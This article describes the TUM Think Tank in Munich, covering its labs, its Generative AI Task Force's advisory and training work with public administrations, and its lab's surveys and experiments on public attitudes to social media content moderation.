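# The TUM Think Tank: AI governance and platform research at the Technical University of Munich

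## How the think tank was founded and how it works

The TUM Think Tank is a unit of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) that brings researchers together with officials, companies and civil society groups to work on problems involving technology and public policy. They usually work in project groups called labs, each focused on one problem. Labs have covered topics including generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or computer code), social media, quantum technology and public transport. Most of the researchers hold ordinary posts elsewhere in the university, so the think tank works more as a meeting place and project office than as a research institute.

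Two EU laws come up repeatedly in this work. The AI Act regulates artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out the duties of online platforms and requires the largest to assess the risks their services create.

Most published accounts of the think tank come from TUM or from the school that houses it. They describe in detail what the think tank produced and whom it met, but include much less about what anyone outside the university then did differently. The distinction matters because an annual report can present a well-attended workshop and a change in the law in similar terms.

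### A school inside a university

The think tank belongs to the Hochschule für Politik München (HfP), known in English as the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy. By the school's own account, the US occupation authorities suggested creating such a school after the war to teach civil servants about democracy and the rule of law, and the Bavarian parliament founded it in July 1950. HfP has its own statute and has been a corporation under public law since 1981, but a sponsoring university awards its degrees. Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität, Munich's other large university, filled this role for decades. TUM took over in December 2014, after a reform that the Bavarian parliament had started the year before, and HfP began to combine political science with technology and the natural sciences in its teaching.

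TUM was short of political scientists, so the parliament approved new professorships in the subject. The first professors started work in March 2016. In 2021 TUM set up a School of Social Sciences and Technology, one of its large teaching and research units. HfP remains legally separate from the school, but TUM's staff profile *Prof. Dr. Urs Gasser* lists Gasser as both rector of HfP and dean of the school. He came to Munich in 2021 from Harvard University, where he had since 2009 been executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which studies the social effects of digital technology.

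That double post matters because the think tank's labs depend on mobility research, machine learning and medicine, which are based outside HfP, in other parts of TUM. A rector of HfP alone would have had about a dozen political science chairs to draw on.

### The founding and the two pillars

The think tank's first lab, the Reboot Social Media Lab, launched in March 2022 as a project group on reforming social media. Markus Siewert, who works on AI, public sector innovation and digital politics, became managing director in April, according to the biographical page *Markus Siewert*. In mid-June the team moved into rooms in HfP's building near Königsplatz, in central Munich.

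HfP explained its reasoning in its activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2022*. The report calls climate protection, the energy crisis and the digital transformation "wicked problems", meaning that they are extremely complex, deeply uncertain and made up of several difficulties at once. HfP concluded that they call for new points of contact between research, business, politics and civil society, where people can talk, learn and try things out. *Tätigkeitsbericht 2023* added that such large challenges can no longer be managed by any one actor alone.

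Two pillars came out of this. The first is a set of applied projects, called labs, which each study one subject in depth, work on solutions and get evidence to policymakers faster than academic publishing would. The second is a network of people and knowledge, built through conferences, workshops and lecture series. *TUM Think Tank*, a page by its partner Agora Verkehrswende, adds that both pillars are supposed to address a "double question": how to design technologies democratically and responsibly, and how to use them for the good of society.

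The claim that these problems are too complex for any one actor is easy to accept, but bringing the actors together won't necessarily solve them. That depends on how they meet and what they do afterwards. The early events were mostly modest. In the winter of 2022/23, a series on governing technology drew about 200 guests over eight evenings, or roughly 25 per evening, about the size of a university seminar. Three short sessions on science communication drew about 50 people in total. The labs contributed more, and one of them had a very successful summer.

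### One project from start to finish: Mobilität.Leben

From June to August 2022, Germany sold a nine-euro monthly ticket for local and regional public transport nationwide. Before that, passengers had faced high prices and many different local fares. For transport researchers, the ticket was a huge experiment, but they had not chosen its start date and had very little time to prepare.

The think tank responded with Mobilität.Leben ("mobility.life"), an accompanying study for the Munich region. Researchers and students from HfP and TUM built it together with the city government, the regional transport association MVV, the city's transport operator MVG and MCube, a Munich research cluster on urban mobility. More than 1,000 residents took part. They answered surveys and gave interviews, and a smartphone app recorded their travel automatically, a combination that HfP called unique in Germany.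 People are poor at remembering their own trips, so the app data can help check whether someone who reports driving less in July actually did.

By the end of 2022, the team had released five project reports and a policy brief without waiting for journal publication, and had given them to the relevant people in the city government, the transport companies and the Bavarian ministries. About 30 interviews and background pieces appeared in the press, on radio and on television. The think tank also ran three webinars on the ticket with Agora Verkehrswende, which works on transport policy, and Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation. The webinars had over 1,000 participants.

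The project's researchers went on to study how households saved energy in the winter of 2022/23, when the war in Ukraine had driven up prices, and then the Deutschlandticket, the permanent successor to the nine-euro ticket. By the end of 2023 the project had more than 3,000 participants. Klaus Bogenberger, a transport researcher, and Allister Loder, who works on mobility policy, led a group that by then included people from HfP and four other parts of TUM, with specialists in vehicle engineering, energy systems, behavioural economics and data science.

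The study is hard to fault as a demonstration of the method, because it addressed a current question, collected data that nobody else was collecting in that form, and gave officials results within months. Hochschule für Politik München credited the team with a substantial contribution to the public debate on transport, and the press coverage supports this. But the think tank chapters of the two activity reports mention no fare, timetable or law that changed because of the study. They also leave out its findings on the ticket and give only the number of reports that contain them.

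### People, money and the list of labs

Neither of those chapters gives the think tank's staff numbers or total budget. HfP reports that in 2023 the think tank worked with 85 professors, postdocs and doctoral students from across TUM and HfP, which is not a count of its employees. It co-organised more than 60 public events and internal workshops for its labs and programmes and hosted another 70 for other people, so more than half of the events it held were someone else's. HfP had taken the early bookings in 2022 as a sign that the university had accepted the think tank as a platform. That is a fair reading, though a free-standing venue in central Munich would probably have found users anyway.

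The only large sum in the 2023 report is €4.2 million in research money, which the think tank won through several grant applications for its labs and programmes. Grants of this kind often run for several years, and the total leaves out whatever HfP and TUM pay for rooms and permanent staff, so it doesn't show the think tank's yearly budget.

The table lists the main groups that the think tank had started by the end of 2024, along with their funders where HfP has named them.

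| Group | Start | Subject | Named source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reboot Social Media Lab | March 2022 | Reform of social media | The think tank itself |
| Mobilität.Leben | 2022 | Travel and energy use around Munich | None named |
| Quantum Social Lab | September 2022 | Social effects of quantum technology | Federal research ministry, for one project |
| Immersive Realities Working Group | Late 2022 | Virtual and augmented reality | None named |
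| Generative AI Task Force | April 2023 | Advice on generative AI | None named |
| Urban Digitainability Lab | 2024 | Digital and sustainable cities | Stiftung Mercator |

A further group, the Content Moderation Lab, studies what people want done about harmful posts, with leaders at TUM and Oxford.

The Quantum Social Lab began with a transatlantic workshop in September 2022 and studies the ethical, legal and social effects of quantum computers, sensors and networks before most of them are in use. Gasser runs it with Fabienne Marco and Philip Pfaller. Its three-year, federally funded project QuantWorld aims to build a learning platform for the public. The Munich School of Politics and Public Policy's *Ein Quantensprung in sozial verantwortlicher Technologie* lists a Fraunhofer institute for IT security and TUM's university hospital among the project's partners.

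The Urban Digitainability Lab is an example of the second pillar operating within the first. It is led by Stefan Wurster, HfP's professor of policy analysis. The lab began by building a network of city officials and researchers who could compare what works, as described in Munich School of Politics and Public Policy's *Stiftung Mercator funds Urban-Digitainability Lab led by Prof. Dr. Stefan Wurster*. Munich School of Politics and Public Policy's *Professorship of Policy Analysis*, the entry for Wurster's chair in HfP's 2024 activity report, records an online launch with over 100 participants and about 15 meetings with city experts and other professionals. The tasks it lists for the lab include impact measurement, which would have helped the earlier labs.

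HfP's selection of partners for 2023 includes several Bavarian ministries, the federal Foreign Office, the consultancy PwC, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (which is close to the Christian Democrats) and Harvard. It lists no funding amounts, so it does not show whether any of these partners are also funders. In 2023 the think tank also joined the Network of Centers for Internet and Society, a worldwide association of some 50 to 60 academic centres and think tanks.

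In the 2023 report, HfP divided the work into six strands instead of the earlier two pillars: building networks, designing with the people affected, making prototypes, advising politicians and training officials, talking with the public, and supporting students. Most of this had been in the plan from the start, but the emphasis on prototypes and on training officials was newer. HfP wrote that it wanted to get beyond "only" thinking and start making things.

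### Fellows and students

The think tank and TUM's School of Social Sciences and Technology jointly run the Friedrich Schiedel Fellowship for Technology in Society, which funds individual researchers. Postdocs and advanced doctoral students can receive up to €20,000 for a twelve-month project if two professors support it, one from that school and one from another part of TUM, according to TUM's *Friedrich Schiedel Fellowship Program for Technology in Society*. The Friedrich Schiedel Foundation provided up to €625,000 for the program, according to India Education Diary's *Technical University of Munich announces Friedrich Schiedel Fellowship for Technology in Society*. Applications for a third round closed in January 2026.

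The Public Policy Impact Program supports student groups that want to advise politicians or build links with business and civil society. The TUM Think Tank funds it partly from grants meant to improve teaching. Two groups took part in the first round, from January to September 2023: 100 Voices One Planet and the Responsible Technology Hub. HfP planned to support five in the second, including a Model United Nations society and a quantum technology club. The Responsible Technology Hub is the clearest case of a student group becoming a working partner. In 2022 it held a film night about social media in the think tank's rooms, and by late 2023 it was helping to organise courses on AI for public officials.

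The quantum lab also trains students. Its first seven "Young Quantum Social Scientists" started in December 2023. Their job was to test QuantWorld's learning modules and help run its public challenges.

### From 2024 to 2026

The think tank's founders have stayed with it. Gasser's TUM profile still lists both of his posts, and Siewert was managing director in May 2025, when he spoke about the labs at TUM-IAS, the university's institute for advanced study. TUM now includes the think tank in larger plans more often.

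In October 2024, TUM announced the TUM Convergence Center, a new site at Munich Airport with about 20,400 square metres for research, student teams and executive education (TUM, 2024). The think tank is to run "pop-up labs" there on current questions about technology and society. The announcement gave no opening date or specific subjects for the labs.

A year later TUM founded a Public Science Lab, which involves people with no connection to the university in research from the beginning, including in deciding what problem to study. The lab is part of the Department of Science, Technology and Society, not the think tank, and started with ecology and urban development. TUM's *Research becomes public* (2025) promises close cooperation between the lab and the think tank. Both aim to involve outsiders in research, but the think tank has mostly worked with organisations, while the lab also wants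 to reach people who had never imagined taking part.

Catalyst GER, from March 2026, is a training programme based on a British model. It is for researchers in the social sciences and humanities whose ideas might otherwise go unused. Putting findings to use was also the weak point in Mobilität.Leben's record. Becker (2026), of TUM's communications office, reported that TUM and the think tank are taking part in the pilot with seven other German universities. Researchers first take an online course on ways of putting their knowledge to use. Teams then apply for workshops with a specific project, which can be a company, a consulting service or a public initiative. The most promising team gets intensive support in a third phase.

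The most recent and most political plan is a Forum for Freedom and Democracy, which TUM (2026) announced in June. TUM was responding to surveys in which 45 percent of Germans trusted democracy, down from 54 percent in 2023. It says the forum will combine the expertise of bodies including the think tank, HfP and the School of Social Sciences and Technology. A gift from Ingeborg Pohl, an honorary senator of the university, makes the forum possible. TUM intends to renovate a building on its main campus for it, with seminar rooms, laboratories for democratic media design and, at its centre, a "Democracy Co-Lab" for civic education. When TUM (2026) publicised the launch again on 26 November, it said the forum aimed to produce concrete ideas for shaping democracy and get the generations to talk to each other.

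## The Generative AI Task Force and its work with public administration

TUM (2023) announced the Generative AI Task Force on 19 April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Four weeks earlier, an open letter had asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. TUM mentioned the letter without taking a side. It said it was acting because many governments, regulators, companies and users were struggling to make informed decisions about how to steer and use generative AI.

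Urs Gasser and Enkelejda Kasneci, a professor of human-centred technologies for learning, became co-chairs of the task force. Gasser's first priority was to develop guidelines and regulatory proposals quickly, so that people could benefit from generative AI while handling its risks responsibly. Kasneci wanted a forum for examining practical problems in depth with the group's experts, and the think tank hoped that public authorities, companies, civil society groups and students would take part. The group also planned to alert people early to developments that might be close. It wanted to involve citizens in this work because the professors sought to study both the technology and how people saw and used it.

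TUM's *New generative AI task force* names 18 founding members, all of them professors.

| Area | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Computing and data | Georg Groh (social computing), Stephan Günnemann (machine learning), Gjergji Kasneci (responsible data science), Alexander Pretschner (software engineering) |
| Medicine and health | Alena Buyx (medical ethics), Stephanie Combs (radiation oncology), Daniel Rückert (AI in medicine), Janina Steinert (global health) |
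| Politics and philosophy | Urs Gasser (public policy), Yannis Theocharis (digital governance), Astrid Séville (political theory), Stefania Centrone (philosophy of science) |
| Law | Christian Djeffal (law and technology), Matthias Grabmair (legal tech), Dirk Heckmann (law and security in digitisation) |
| Education | Enkelejda Kasneci (technologies for learning) |
| Design and management | Annette Diefenthaler (design), Isabell Welpe (strategy and organisation) |

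As many members came from health as from computing, and fewer came from law. This mix suited a group meant to advise hospitals, courts and schools on using AI, but was less obviously suited to predicting what the next models would be able to do. By the end of the year, HfP counted 23 members from five TUM schools and HfP itself. The newcomers seem to have included the software engineer Stephan Krusche, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge and Ingo Weber, who works on developing and running IT services.

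### Few documents, many conversations

The promised guidelines are hard to find. In its activity report for 2023, Hochschule für Politik München (HfP) describes the task force's policy advice almost entirely as meetings and cooperation. Members appeared as experts before federal and state parliamentary committees. They also worked with the Foreign Office, the German development agency GIZ and governments in Latin America and Asia. Topics included how to set up a regulator and how to run an AI sandbox, a supervised trial in which developers can test a system before general release. HfP does not name the committees or say what the experts recommended.

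HfP also says that task force members informed the update of the federal government's AI strategy through an OECD review of AI in Germany. The OECD concluded that Germany had solid strategies for AI in the public sector but could progress faster with stronger arrangements for implementation and coordination. It praised the commitment to put a data lab in every federal ministry and noted delays in setting up an advice centre for AI in public administration. Task force members may well have argued for some of this, but HfP doesn't report what they told the reviewers, and the OECD presumably heard similar points from other people.

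Some task force members also wrote about AI separately. *KI in der Verwaltung* ("AI in administration"; Djeffal and Richter, 2024) is an eight-page report for DUZ, a German higher-education publisher. Djeffal was a founding member of the task force, but the task force did not issue the report.

### Generative AI in education

The most substantial paper by task force members, "ChatGPT for good?", appeared in the journal *Learning and Individual Differences* shortly before TUM announced the task force. It covers the opportunities and challenges of large language models for education. Kasneci was the lead author, and five of the 23 authors became founding members of the task force. "ChatGPT for good?" argues that teachers and learners need to understand how the models work and where they fail unexpectedly, and that schools should centre their use of the models on critical thinking and fact-checking.

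The task force published short interviews with its members. Garcia (2024), in *Generative AI Taskforce*, summarised a five-minute interview with Krusche in January 2024. Krusche discussed a plan to build IRIS, an AI assistant, into Artemis, a teaching platform used at TUM. IRIS would answer students' questions and generate feedback and learning material, which should save instructors a lot of work. The obstacle was privacy, because open-source models were noticeably worse than proprietary ones at the time, and a university that wanted good answers had trouble keeping students' data on its own systems. The interview also included a call for students and professors to develop guidelines on generative AI together.

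In 2023 Gasser's chair was also developing a risk-assessment tool for schools and other groups that wanted to use AI for learning, and Gasser co-organised a workshop on AI ethics in education. The chair teaches a seminar on governing generative AI, in which students compare European and American rules and practise some coding.

TUM has written an AI strategy that runs to 2030 and covers teaching, research and administration. The university's seven schools and several central offices worked on it. The strategy is much closer to the general guidance that the task force had promised, but it is for TUM rather than outside decision-makers.

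### Citizens and early warning

The task force worked with citizens mainly at public events. In 2023 its researchers went to the Festival der Zukunft ("festival of the future") at the Deutsches Museum, Munich's museum of science and technology, and to a street festival in the city's museum quarter. Visitors young and old tried out ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, and talked with the researchers about how generative AI might affect democracy, work and everyday life. The think tank also helped organise a conference at Harvard in May 2023, where over 100 people from five continents discussed possible futures with generative AI.

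Another of the think tank's groups, the Immersive Realities Working Group, planned to explain AI by letting people talk to it. In its prototype, users enter a virtual world and learn how language models work by talking to avatars that run on them. The idea won an internal competition in autumn 2023, and the developers expected to show the first avatars in 2024 and collect users' reactions.

These are good ways to introduce people to the technology. For early warning, someone also has to write down what they expect and by when, so that officials can prepare and critics can check the forecast later. Hochschule für Politik München mentions no such forecast in its 2023 report.

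### Training officials

The forum for practical problems produced the most visible results, particularly for public administration. In September and December 2023, the task force ran courses on assessing AI for use in administration, together with the Responsible Technology Hub and GovTech Campus Deutschland, an organisation that connects public authorities with technology companies. More than 100 officials from federal, state and local government attended. HfP does not report what they did differently afterwards. TUM's *AI Governance* also mentions a separate "challenges forum" for companies, without naming the companies or challenges.

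The think tank and the GovTech Campus then began developing a technology curriculum for public administration. According to HfP München, they launched the project with a workshop and intended the training to keep pace with the technology. Their next joint event, TUM's *Public Makers Bootcamp* (2024), was a weekend of talks and group work in October 2024 on changing the public sector. Munich Startup listed university students as its target group. The bootcamp may have persuaded some of them to work for the state, but it did not train existing public employees. HfP München also reported that the think tank's urban lab formed partnerships with several German cities to study and advise on smart-city projects.

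Members of the task force helped run an "AI Governance Clinic" in Thailand with the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), a government body, and the Digital Asia Hub, a research organisation whose board Gasser chairs. TUM's *Insights from Building an AI Governance Clinic in Thailand* describes the problem they were working on. Many ethical principles for AI already existed, but turning them into everyday practice was hard, especially where resources were very short. Gasser and Constanze Albrecht wrote a short essay on the first lessons.

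ETDA now has an AI Governance Centre, which appears to have grown out of the clinic and shares its abbreviation. Bangkok Post's *Ins and outs of AI governance* reports that organisations have sent the centre many questions about whether they can legally and ethically use tools such as ChatGPT. On 30 October 2024, the digital ministry and ETDA issued a generative AI guideline for organisations through the centre (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued DE and ETDA Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organisations*, 2024). The following June, Thailand announced another centre in Bangkok, supported by ETDA and UNESCO, to train people across the Asia-Pacific region (Tech for Good Institute, *Rules in Action*). Researchers from Munich therefore probably helped to start a body that went on to advise organisations across Thailand. It is unclear how much of the advice came from them, since ETDA also wanted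 it to match UNESCO's ethical guidelines.

### The Bavarian Supreme Audit Office

The best test of the task force's practical work in Bavaria is its project with the state's Supreme Audit Office, which checks how the state government uses public money. According to the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Jahresbericht 2026* (2026), the Bavarian constitution lets the office examine every area of state activity that affects public finances. Its auditors plan their own audits, visit the bodies concerned, write up the results and discuss them with those bodies. Much of this work is reading and drafting, which language models can speed up.

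Auditors also need to know about AI so that they can check how public bodies use it. If a ministry used AI to sort grant applications, for example, an auditor would need to tell whether it sorted them properly. Rechnungshof Österreich's *Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz*, the AI strategy of Austria's national audit office, treats this as a separate skill that takes specialist knowledge and its own audit methods. The Bavarian office probably had both needs, though neither it nor the think tank seems to have published what the office asked for.

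The think tank's partner was byte, the Bavarian Agency for Digital Affairs. The Willy Brandt School of Public Policy's *Project Group on digital transformation in the public sector visits byte* describes the agency as a central advice and support unit for Bavaria's digital transformation. In late 2023, byte and the task force were preparing an "AI roadshow" for the state ministries. They wanted to teach officials about the opportunities and risks of generative AI and try out specific uses with them.

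The roadshow reached the audit office on 24 April 2024, when Djeffal (2024) gave a lecture on AI, auditing and the law, *Künstliche Intelligenz, Rechnungsprüfung und Recht*. HfP München's *Bavaria's administrations on the path to digital transformation* suggests a bigger project, with the think tank "bringing innovative AI solutions" to the auditors, but the two-sentence notice does not specify the solutions or mention any testing. The evidence supports a training event with at least one lecture, and perhaps some of the practical exercises the organisers had planned, but not that the task force built software for the auditors.

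Two years later, in a job advert that closed in April 2026, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof (2026) told applicants that its staff used tools such as AI and the data analysis program Power BI in their daily work. The roadshow may have encouraged this, but the office had other sources of help. A working group of the Bavarian ministries wrote an AI guide for public authorities in 2024. The new edition, *Leitfaden für Behörden* (Bayerisches Staatsministerium der Finanzen und für Heimat, 2025), includes checklists for using AI applications and advice on running AI projects. AI tools had also become common in offices by then, so the auditors might well have adopted them without TUM's visit.

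The audit offices of three other German states, Baden-Württemberg, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia, documented their work better. They ran a joint project to try out AI in different areas of their work. Landesrechnungshof NRW's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Fokus der Rechnungshöfe* (2025) reports that they presented early findings to colleagues in Darmstadt in February 2025. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that they presented the results of the first phase in Düsseldorf a year later. The Bavarian event may have been just as useful to its participants, but an auditor elsewhere would struggle to learn anything from it.

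### From chatbots to agents

In 2023 most officials who used generative AI typed a question and read the answer. German authorities are now also trying out agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with less supervision. In *Deutschland kann KI*, the federal digital ministry (BMDS) has published results from a first pilot. The programme behind it, the Agentic AI Hub, brings start-ups and local authorities together for three-month pilots (Wachsmann 2026, *KI und Evaluation*).

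The advice in "ChatGPT for good?" to check facts and think critically still works when a person reads the output before using it, but it is not enough for an agent that can send a letter or change a record before anyone has looked. An authority using such an agent also has to decide in advance what the agent may do alone and which steps need a human's approval, and keep a log so that staff can find and undo mistakes. Training officials only to judge a chatbot's answers would not prepare them for this.

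Sandboxes have remained more relevant, because trying out a system under supervision makes even more sense when the system can act, provided that the trial limits what it can reach. Deciding who should supervise is difficult. Participants in discussions reported in Tech for Good Institute's *Governing Frontier Technologies in Thailand* pointed out that agents and other new technologies often fall under several ministries and sets of laws at once. A sandbox run by a single regulator might therefore miss some of the risks.

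It is unclear whether the task force is still working on such questions. An undated web page from Gasser's chair describes it in the present tense as a group of over 20 professorships that contributes to policy debates. However, the audit office visit of April 2024 is the last dated event clearly linked to it, and TUM does not seem to have announced its end or a successor. The think tank has continued to work on technology in government under other names. In TUM's *GovTech Series* (2025), for example, it invited the public to meet a different start-up founder each month.

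## Research on social media and what people want moderated

The think tank's research on social media is much easier to check than its advice on generative AI, because the researchers published experiments and surveys along with their methods. The research began with the Reboot Social Media Lab. At the lab's launch on 25 March 2022, 11 teams from fields including political science, computer science, education and health science presented project ideas, according to the TUM Think Tank (2022). By the end of the year, the lab had six research groups. According to Hochschule für Politik München, they aim to improve people's social media skills, make public debate on the platforms healthier, and turn the platforms back into tools for the common good.

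The lab also invited people who wanted to replace the big platforms. Till Behnke, chief executive of nebenan.de, presented the German neighbourhood network as an alternative to the global companies, and Charles Bahr, a former TikTok manager, pitched a new platform for Generation Z. The two projects below focused on existing platforms.

### Letting users assess the risks

REMODE, short for "Re-Booting Content Moderation", deals with a duty in the Digital Services Act (DSA). At least once a year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children. They must then take reasonable steps against those risks, for example by changing how they recommend posts, and pay for an independent audit.

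TUM's *REMODE* points out that platforms should carry out these assessments together with their users and other people affected. This expectation appears in a recital of the DSA, an explanatory passage before the binding articles, and applies only "where appropriate". The DSA doesn't specify a method, so a platform could count a single focus group as participation.

Christian Djeffal, the law professor who later joined the Generative AI Task Force, and the research assistant Daan Herpers set out to develop a method that draws on participatory technology assessment, in which members of the public help judge a technology, and participatory design, in which users help shape a product. One example they give of a risk is a personalised feed that nudges young people towards self-destructive behaviour. In that case, young users might first describe how the feed changed after they watched certain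 videos. They could then work with designers on remedies, such as a way to reset the feed. The platform would record in its assessment which remedies it adopted and why.

The project promised a toolbox, a collection of good practices and an overview of design solutions. TUM's description doesn't name any platform that had agreed to try them. This is a serious gap, because a company has little reason to let outsiders redesign its feed unless a regulator expects it to.

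The other project, TUM's *Platforms for the People*, studied how hostile posts affect the people who see them, from psychological illness to withdrawal from politics. Yannis Theocharis, TUM's professor of digital governance, worked on it with Franziska Pradel and Jan Zilinsky. They started from the observation that users perceive and react to the same negative post differently, and planned experiments, policy briefs and workshops. Theocharis now leads the Content Moderation Lab with Spyros Kosmidis, a political scientist at Oxford, and the lab has studied the same questions well beyond Munich.

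### The ten-country survey

In February 2025 the Content Moderation Lab published *Content Warning*, a report on a survey of about 13,500 people in ten countries. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had announced that Meta would loosen its moderation. Like Elon Musk, the owner of X, he presented looser rules as a defence of free speech.

TUM's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025) reports that 79 percent of respondents think platforms should remove incitement to violence. The share was 86 percent in Germany, Brazil and Slovakia, but 63 percent in the US. Only 17 percent would let users post offensive content to criticise particular groups of people. Support for this was highest in the US (29 percent) and lowest in Brazil (9 percent).

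People agreed much less about who should keep social media safe. Overall, 35 percent held platforms mainly responsible, 31 percent individual citizens and 30 percent governments. Germans mostly chose platforms (39 percent) or the government (37 percent), whereas 39 percent of Swedes chose citizens and only 14 percent of Slovaks chose the government. When asked who was best placed to act against hate speech, 43 percent chose platforms, 25 percent governments and 19 percent citizens, according to heise online's *Social media*. Some respondents evidently think platforms are best placed to act but not mainly responsible for doing so.

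Theocharis saw "widespread resignation" in the answers. Of those surveyed, 59 percent thought rudeness, intolerance or hate were unavoidable on social media, and 65 percent expected aggressive comments if they gave their views. Theocharis worries that people are getting used to abuse and that this makes it seem normal. A survey taken once can't show whether this is happening, and only 20 percent thought they sometimes had to be rude to get their opinion across.

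### How far to trust the numbers

The polling firm Bilendi & Respondi ran the survey online from 24 October to 26 November 2024. It set quotas for age, gender and education in each country so that the sample would resemble the population in those respects. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 13,475 respondents. The national samples ranged from 1,290 people in the US to 1,381 in Greece.

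If these were random samples of about 1,350 people each, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence would be at most 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,350), or about 2.7 percentage points. It would be smaller for results further from 50 percent: 2.6 points for the American 63 percent and 1.8 for the German 86 percent. The 23-point gap between the two countries would have a margin of about 3.2 points, so sampling chance could not explain it. The overall figures for citizens and governments as the responsible party, 31 and 30 percent, are too close to rank.

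The samples weren't random. The respondents came from people who take online surveys, and nobody was over 69. TUM calls the study representative, but Quint (2026), who reused the German data in a paper with Theocharis, Kosmidis and Margaret Roberts, described the German sample as not fully representative. It had slightly too few highly educated people, because the polling firm couldn't fill that quota, and it included only people who identified as male or female.

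None of the quotas covered political views. In most of the countries, people on the right are less supportive of removing posts, so a panel with too many left-leaning members would make moderation look more popular than it is. This could easily move the 79 percent figure by a few points. It seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between Germany and the US, because the two panels would have to be badly skewed in opposite directions.

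The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. TUM describes the 79 percent as wanting incitement "removed". *What People Want from Platforms Isn’t What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling*, a May 2025 essay by Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, describes the same result as support for having such speech "banned". A platform can remove a post under its own rules, while a ban sounds more like a law, and some people will want one without the other.

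Respondents also weighed free speech against the harm it might cause, on a scale from 0 (free speech) to 100 (protection from harm). The average was 37.4 in Sweden, 41.8 in Greece and 42.4 in the US, all on the free speech side, and 56.3 in South Africa. But when the same people imagined a platform "completely free of misinformation" because of moderation and one where users could post anything, most leaned towards the moderated platform.

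That second question makes moderation look very attractive because its imaginary platform catches every false post, with no mention of true posts deleted by mistake. Real platforms miss some false posts and delete some true ones. When asked instead about news that the government considered false, 44 percent of all respondents and 51 percent of those in Germany thought users should be free to spread it. People seem to like the result of moderation more than they trust any particular authority to decide what is true.

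### Why people tolerate posts they dislike

The researchers had found much weaker support for moderation in experiments they began in 2022 with a grant from the think tank. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports these experiments. The participants were American adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and each saw one post chosen at random. In the first study, of 5,130 people, the posts were about LGBTQ people, billionaires or the driver of a pickup truck with Christian bumper stickers.

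Some posts criticised the target without abuse, some were rude, and some were intolerant, such as "your kind is not welcome here". The harshest contained a threat to punch the target in the face. Another group of participants saw a harmless post unrelated to any of the targets. Everyone then chose what a company like Facebook or Twitter should do: nothing, add a warning label, show the post to fewer people, remove it or suspend the account.

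Compared with criticism without abuse, uncivil and intolerant posts each raised the share of people who wanted some action by about 19 percentage points, and threats raised it by 42. Across the different kinds of attack, 58 percent wanted some action when the target was LGBTQ people, compared with 36 percent for the Christian driver and 21 percent for billionaires. Even when the post threatened to punch the driver, only about 45 percent wanted the platform to do anything, and most of them were content with a warning label.

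A second study, of 3,734 people, used Democrats and Republicans as targets. Threats again had by far the largest effect, at 52 points. There was only limited evidence that people were more protective of their own party than of the other. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want moderation even when the victim was a Republican. The team also repeated the LGBTQ experiment with 1,200 people two weeks after Musk bought Twitter, to see whether the takeover had changed people's minds, and got much the same result.

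The researchers assigned the posts at random, so the comparisons between them are reliable. The overall levels of support are less reliable because they depend on who signs up to Prolific. Democrats were overrepresented, so a balanced sample would probably have wanted even less moderation.

Differences between the studies may explain why the same group of researchers found "limited demand" for moderation in the experiments but a large majority in favour of it in the survey. The survey result was about incitement to violence, which almost everyone considers the worst category, while many posts in the experiments were only rude or bigoted. It is also easier to agree that platforms should remove incitement in general than to judge an actual post, because the reader has to decide whether the writer means it and may not much like the target. Finally, the experiments covered only Americans, who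 were less keen on removal than the other nationalities in the survey.

The 2026 paper by Theocharis and colleagues helps to test this explanation because the ten-country sample responded to a specific post. Respondents had to imagine that someone had attacked a person over their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, writing that "they" should be punished and calling them "filthy animals". The researchers based the text on an example of forbidden hate speech in X's rules. The table gives the results by country, taken from the paper's *Online Supplementary Materials*.

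| Country | Respondents | Remove post or suspend account | Add label or reduce reach | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1,380 | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| Brazil | 1,364 | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| South Africa | 1,324 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Germany | 1,353 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| Australia | 1,308 | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 1,348 | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| Slovakia | 1,379 | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| Sweden | 1,348 | 66% | 23% | 10% |
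| Greece | 1,381 | 66% | 27% | 7% |
| United States | 1,290 | 56% | 29% | 14% |

People want platforms to act on a particular post if it is bad enough. The American numbers also fit the earlier experiments fairly well. In 2022, about 52 percent wanted a threat against LGBTQ people removed or its author suspended. In 2024, 60 percent wanted the same for the "filthy animals" post when it attacked someone's sexual orientation. The comparison is rough because the posts and samples differed.

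The paper describes the US and Sweden as standing apart from the other countries, although Greece is level with Sweden on support for removal. The main difference between those two is that more Greeks want labels and fewer want to do nothing. Political ideology mattered in most countries. In Germany, people on the far right of the sample were about 20 points less likely to want removal or suspension than people on the far left, but there was no clear difference in Slovakia and South Africa. How people weighed free speech against harm predicted their answers in all ten countries, with gaps of 11 points in Slovakia and about 30 in Sweden and the US.

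The researchers chose an extreme post with no context so that it would mean the same thing everywhere and the countries could be compared, but such a post is an easy case. Moderators spend much of their time on jokes, slurs with several meanings and posts that are nasty without being threatening. The 2022 experiments are still the better guide to those posts. A related project, ToxicAInment, studies harmful content that passes as entertainment on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and is funded by bidt, the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation.

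In their 2025 essay, Theocharis and colleagues called the choice between free speech and censorship a misleading one that serves technology companies. Their data support the first part, since most people want something in between, but don't measure the companies' motives. *Public Attitudes on Content Moderation and Freedom of Expression*, the researchers' summary for bidt, also cited X's falling engagement and profits as a sign that users prefer moderation. This is weak evidence, because X's owner, much of its staff and many of its policies changed in a short time.

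### Who reports illegal posts

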